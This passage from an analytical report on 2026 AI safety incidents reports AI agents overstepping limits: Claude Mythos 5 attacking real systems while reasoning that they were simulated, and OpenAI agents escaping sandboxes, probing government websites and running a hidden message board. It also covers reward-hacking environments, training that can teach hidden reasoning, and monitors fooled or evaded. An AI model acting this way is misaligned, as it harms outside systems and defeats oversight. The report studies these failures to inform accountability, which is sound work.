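The company also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Further experiments suggested that this explanation was too generous. When researchers re-ran parts of the most serious incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a mixture of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it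 continue.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the clearest statement by a developer that growth outpaced its checks. By spring 2026, the company was producing reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than its systems could vet them. Some tasks rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had to judge each flagged environment, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix them. The company also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It traced this to misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

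In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. These changes came months before the July disclosures, so public pressure over those incidents can't explain them. They are a good example of a growing company using its staff for repairs, but the repairs largely left out tests run by outside partners, where the incidents took place.

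Anthropic suspects that the faulty environments contributed to the incidents. To test part of this idea, it trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its test environment, while the same model before this training and several released Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that bad environments can produce this kind of behaviour when concentrated in training, but not that they produced it in Claude Mythos 5. In the later assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which had not become more frequent during the training runs it examined.

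The documents strongly support the claim that growth caused the backlog, but only weakly support the claim that the backlog caused the break-ins. Better monitoring played a limited part in revealing the incidents, because Anthropic began searching for them after a competitor's disclosure. Before that, automated systems generally reviewed a sample of test transcripts after the tests had run. Some monitors might still have failed. When Anthropic tried its newer offline monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they classified the environment as simulated because of the model's reasoning. The company's new live blocking system reliably caught the behaviour.

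The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a separate, longer-lasting fault: filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. As with both companies' cybersecurity tests, protections that covered ordinary customers did not cover a less visible use of the models. A fast-growing developer keeps adding such uses, and someone has to check which safeguards apply to each.

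### Pauses and promises under competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened an earlier promise to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on published plans such as its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic meets these goals, but they constrain the company less than a promise to pause would.

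Competition is the obvious reason for the change, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers and influence without making the industry safer. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it calls for a verifiable system that would slow all developers together. Yet it still paused some work after weakening the promise. It froze changes to its higher-risk training environments in April and suspended those environments for several weeks after the July incidents.

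OpenAI has paused training twice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models intended for release, while its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company used the time to tighten isolation and expand monitoring. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are now expected to stop the activity.

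The second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The Straits Times gives a different trigger, a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days.

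During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, even though OpenAI had spent part of the summer strengthening the same defences. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training, and says it found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors noticing. The episode suggests that a short pause can be useful and that the summer's work had missed a lot.

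The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, too short to weaken OpenAI's position much. Losing 25 days of progress would leave the hypothetical developer whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year behind by a factor of about 1.2, and OpenAI did not stop all its research. OpenAI may find larger sacrifices harder. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, the day after California sued. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable but harder to control. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed a stage of pretraining to improve safety. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases.

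### Outside assessments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, outside experts graded seven AI developers on 33 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored higher than a D for its plans to keep advanced systems under control.

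An index like this mainly measures what companies publish. It can show that a developer has no whistleblowing policy or has not reported its safety tests, but it can't detect a fault that the developer hasn't disclosed or hasn't found. When the July 2025 grades came out, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had been off for contractors for about two months. The grades also depend on the experts' judgement, and the institute's position on AI risk may influence which indicators it chooses.

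Investigators inside a company can find more. In a pilot review they described in October 2026, METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. METR has argued for investigations that trace an incident to particular training runs and test whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says these could take weeks or months, compared with the six days at OpenAI.

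Access has since improved. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. These reviews could show whether the repairs work, if the companies let the reviewers publish their findings.

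### The missing figures

No developer publishes a consistent rate of incidents per unit of use. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but without the number of tests, nobody can tell whether that rate is high or rising. Anthropic's rate depends heavily on the denominator. The three incidents it first reported involved six test runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. With a fourth incident included, the count is seven runs out of about 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The 141,000 runs were cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, while the 481 million transcripts include much work in which a break-in was never likely. A useful rate would be based on similar tasks each year and published with the number of those tasks the developer had monitored.

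Outsiders also don't know what share of compute and staff goes to safety. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitors. The company's total compute also includes unmonitored work and most training compute, so monitoring's share of the total is smaller. Anthropic's 150 reassigned engineers are hard to interpret because the company did not say how many people worked on safety before or how many stayed.

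The time between a fault and its repair is the easiest of these figures to collect, because incident reports already contain some of the dates.

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Delay | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board among OpenAI's agents | 12 May 2026 | Late May | About 2 weeks | An internal team's observation |
| Main intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An OpenAI alert and contact with Hugging Face |
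| Earliest of the incidents Anthropic first reported | April | Late July | About 3 months | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Preparation for METR's review |

An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board within about two weeks, but the company took about eight more weeks to shut it down for good, so detection speed alone would make the response look better than it was. Four incidents are too few to compare the companies, and the table omits any incidents that neither company has found. If developers published these dates for every serious incident, along with the amount of work they monitored, outsiders could check whether detection and repair were keeping up with growth.
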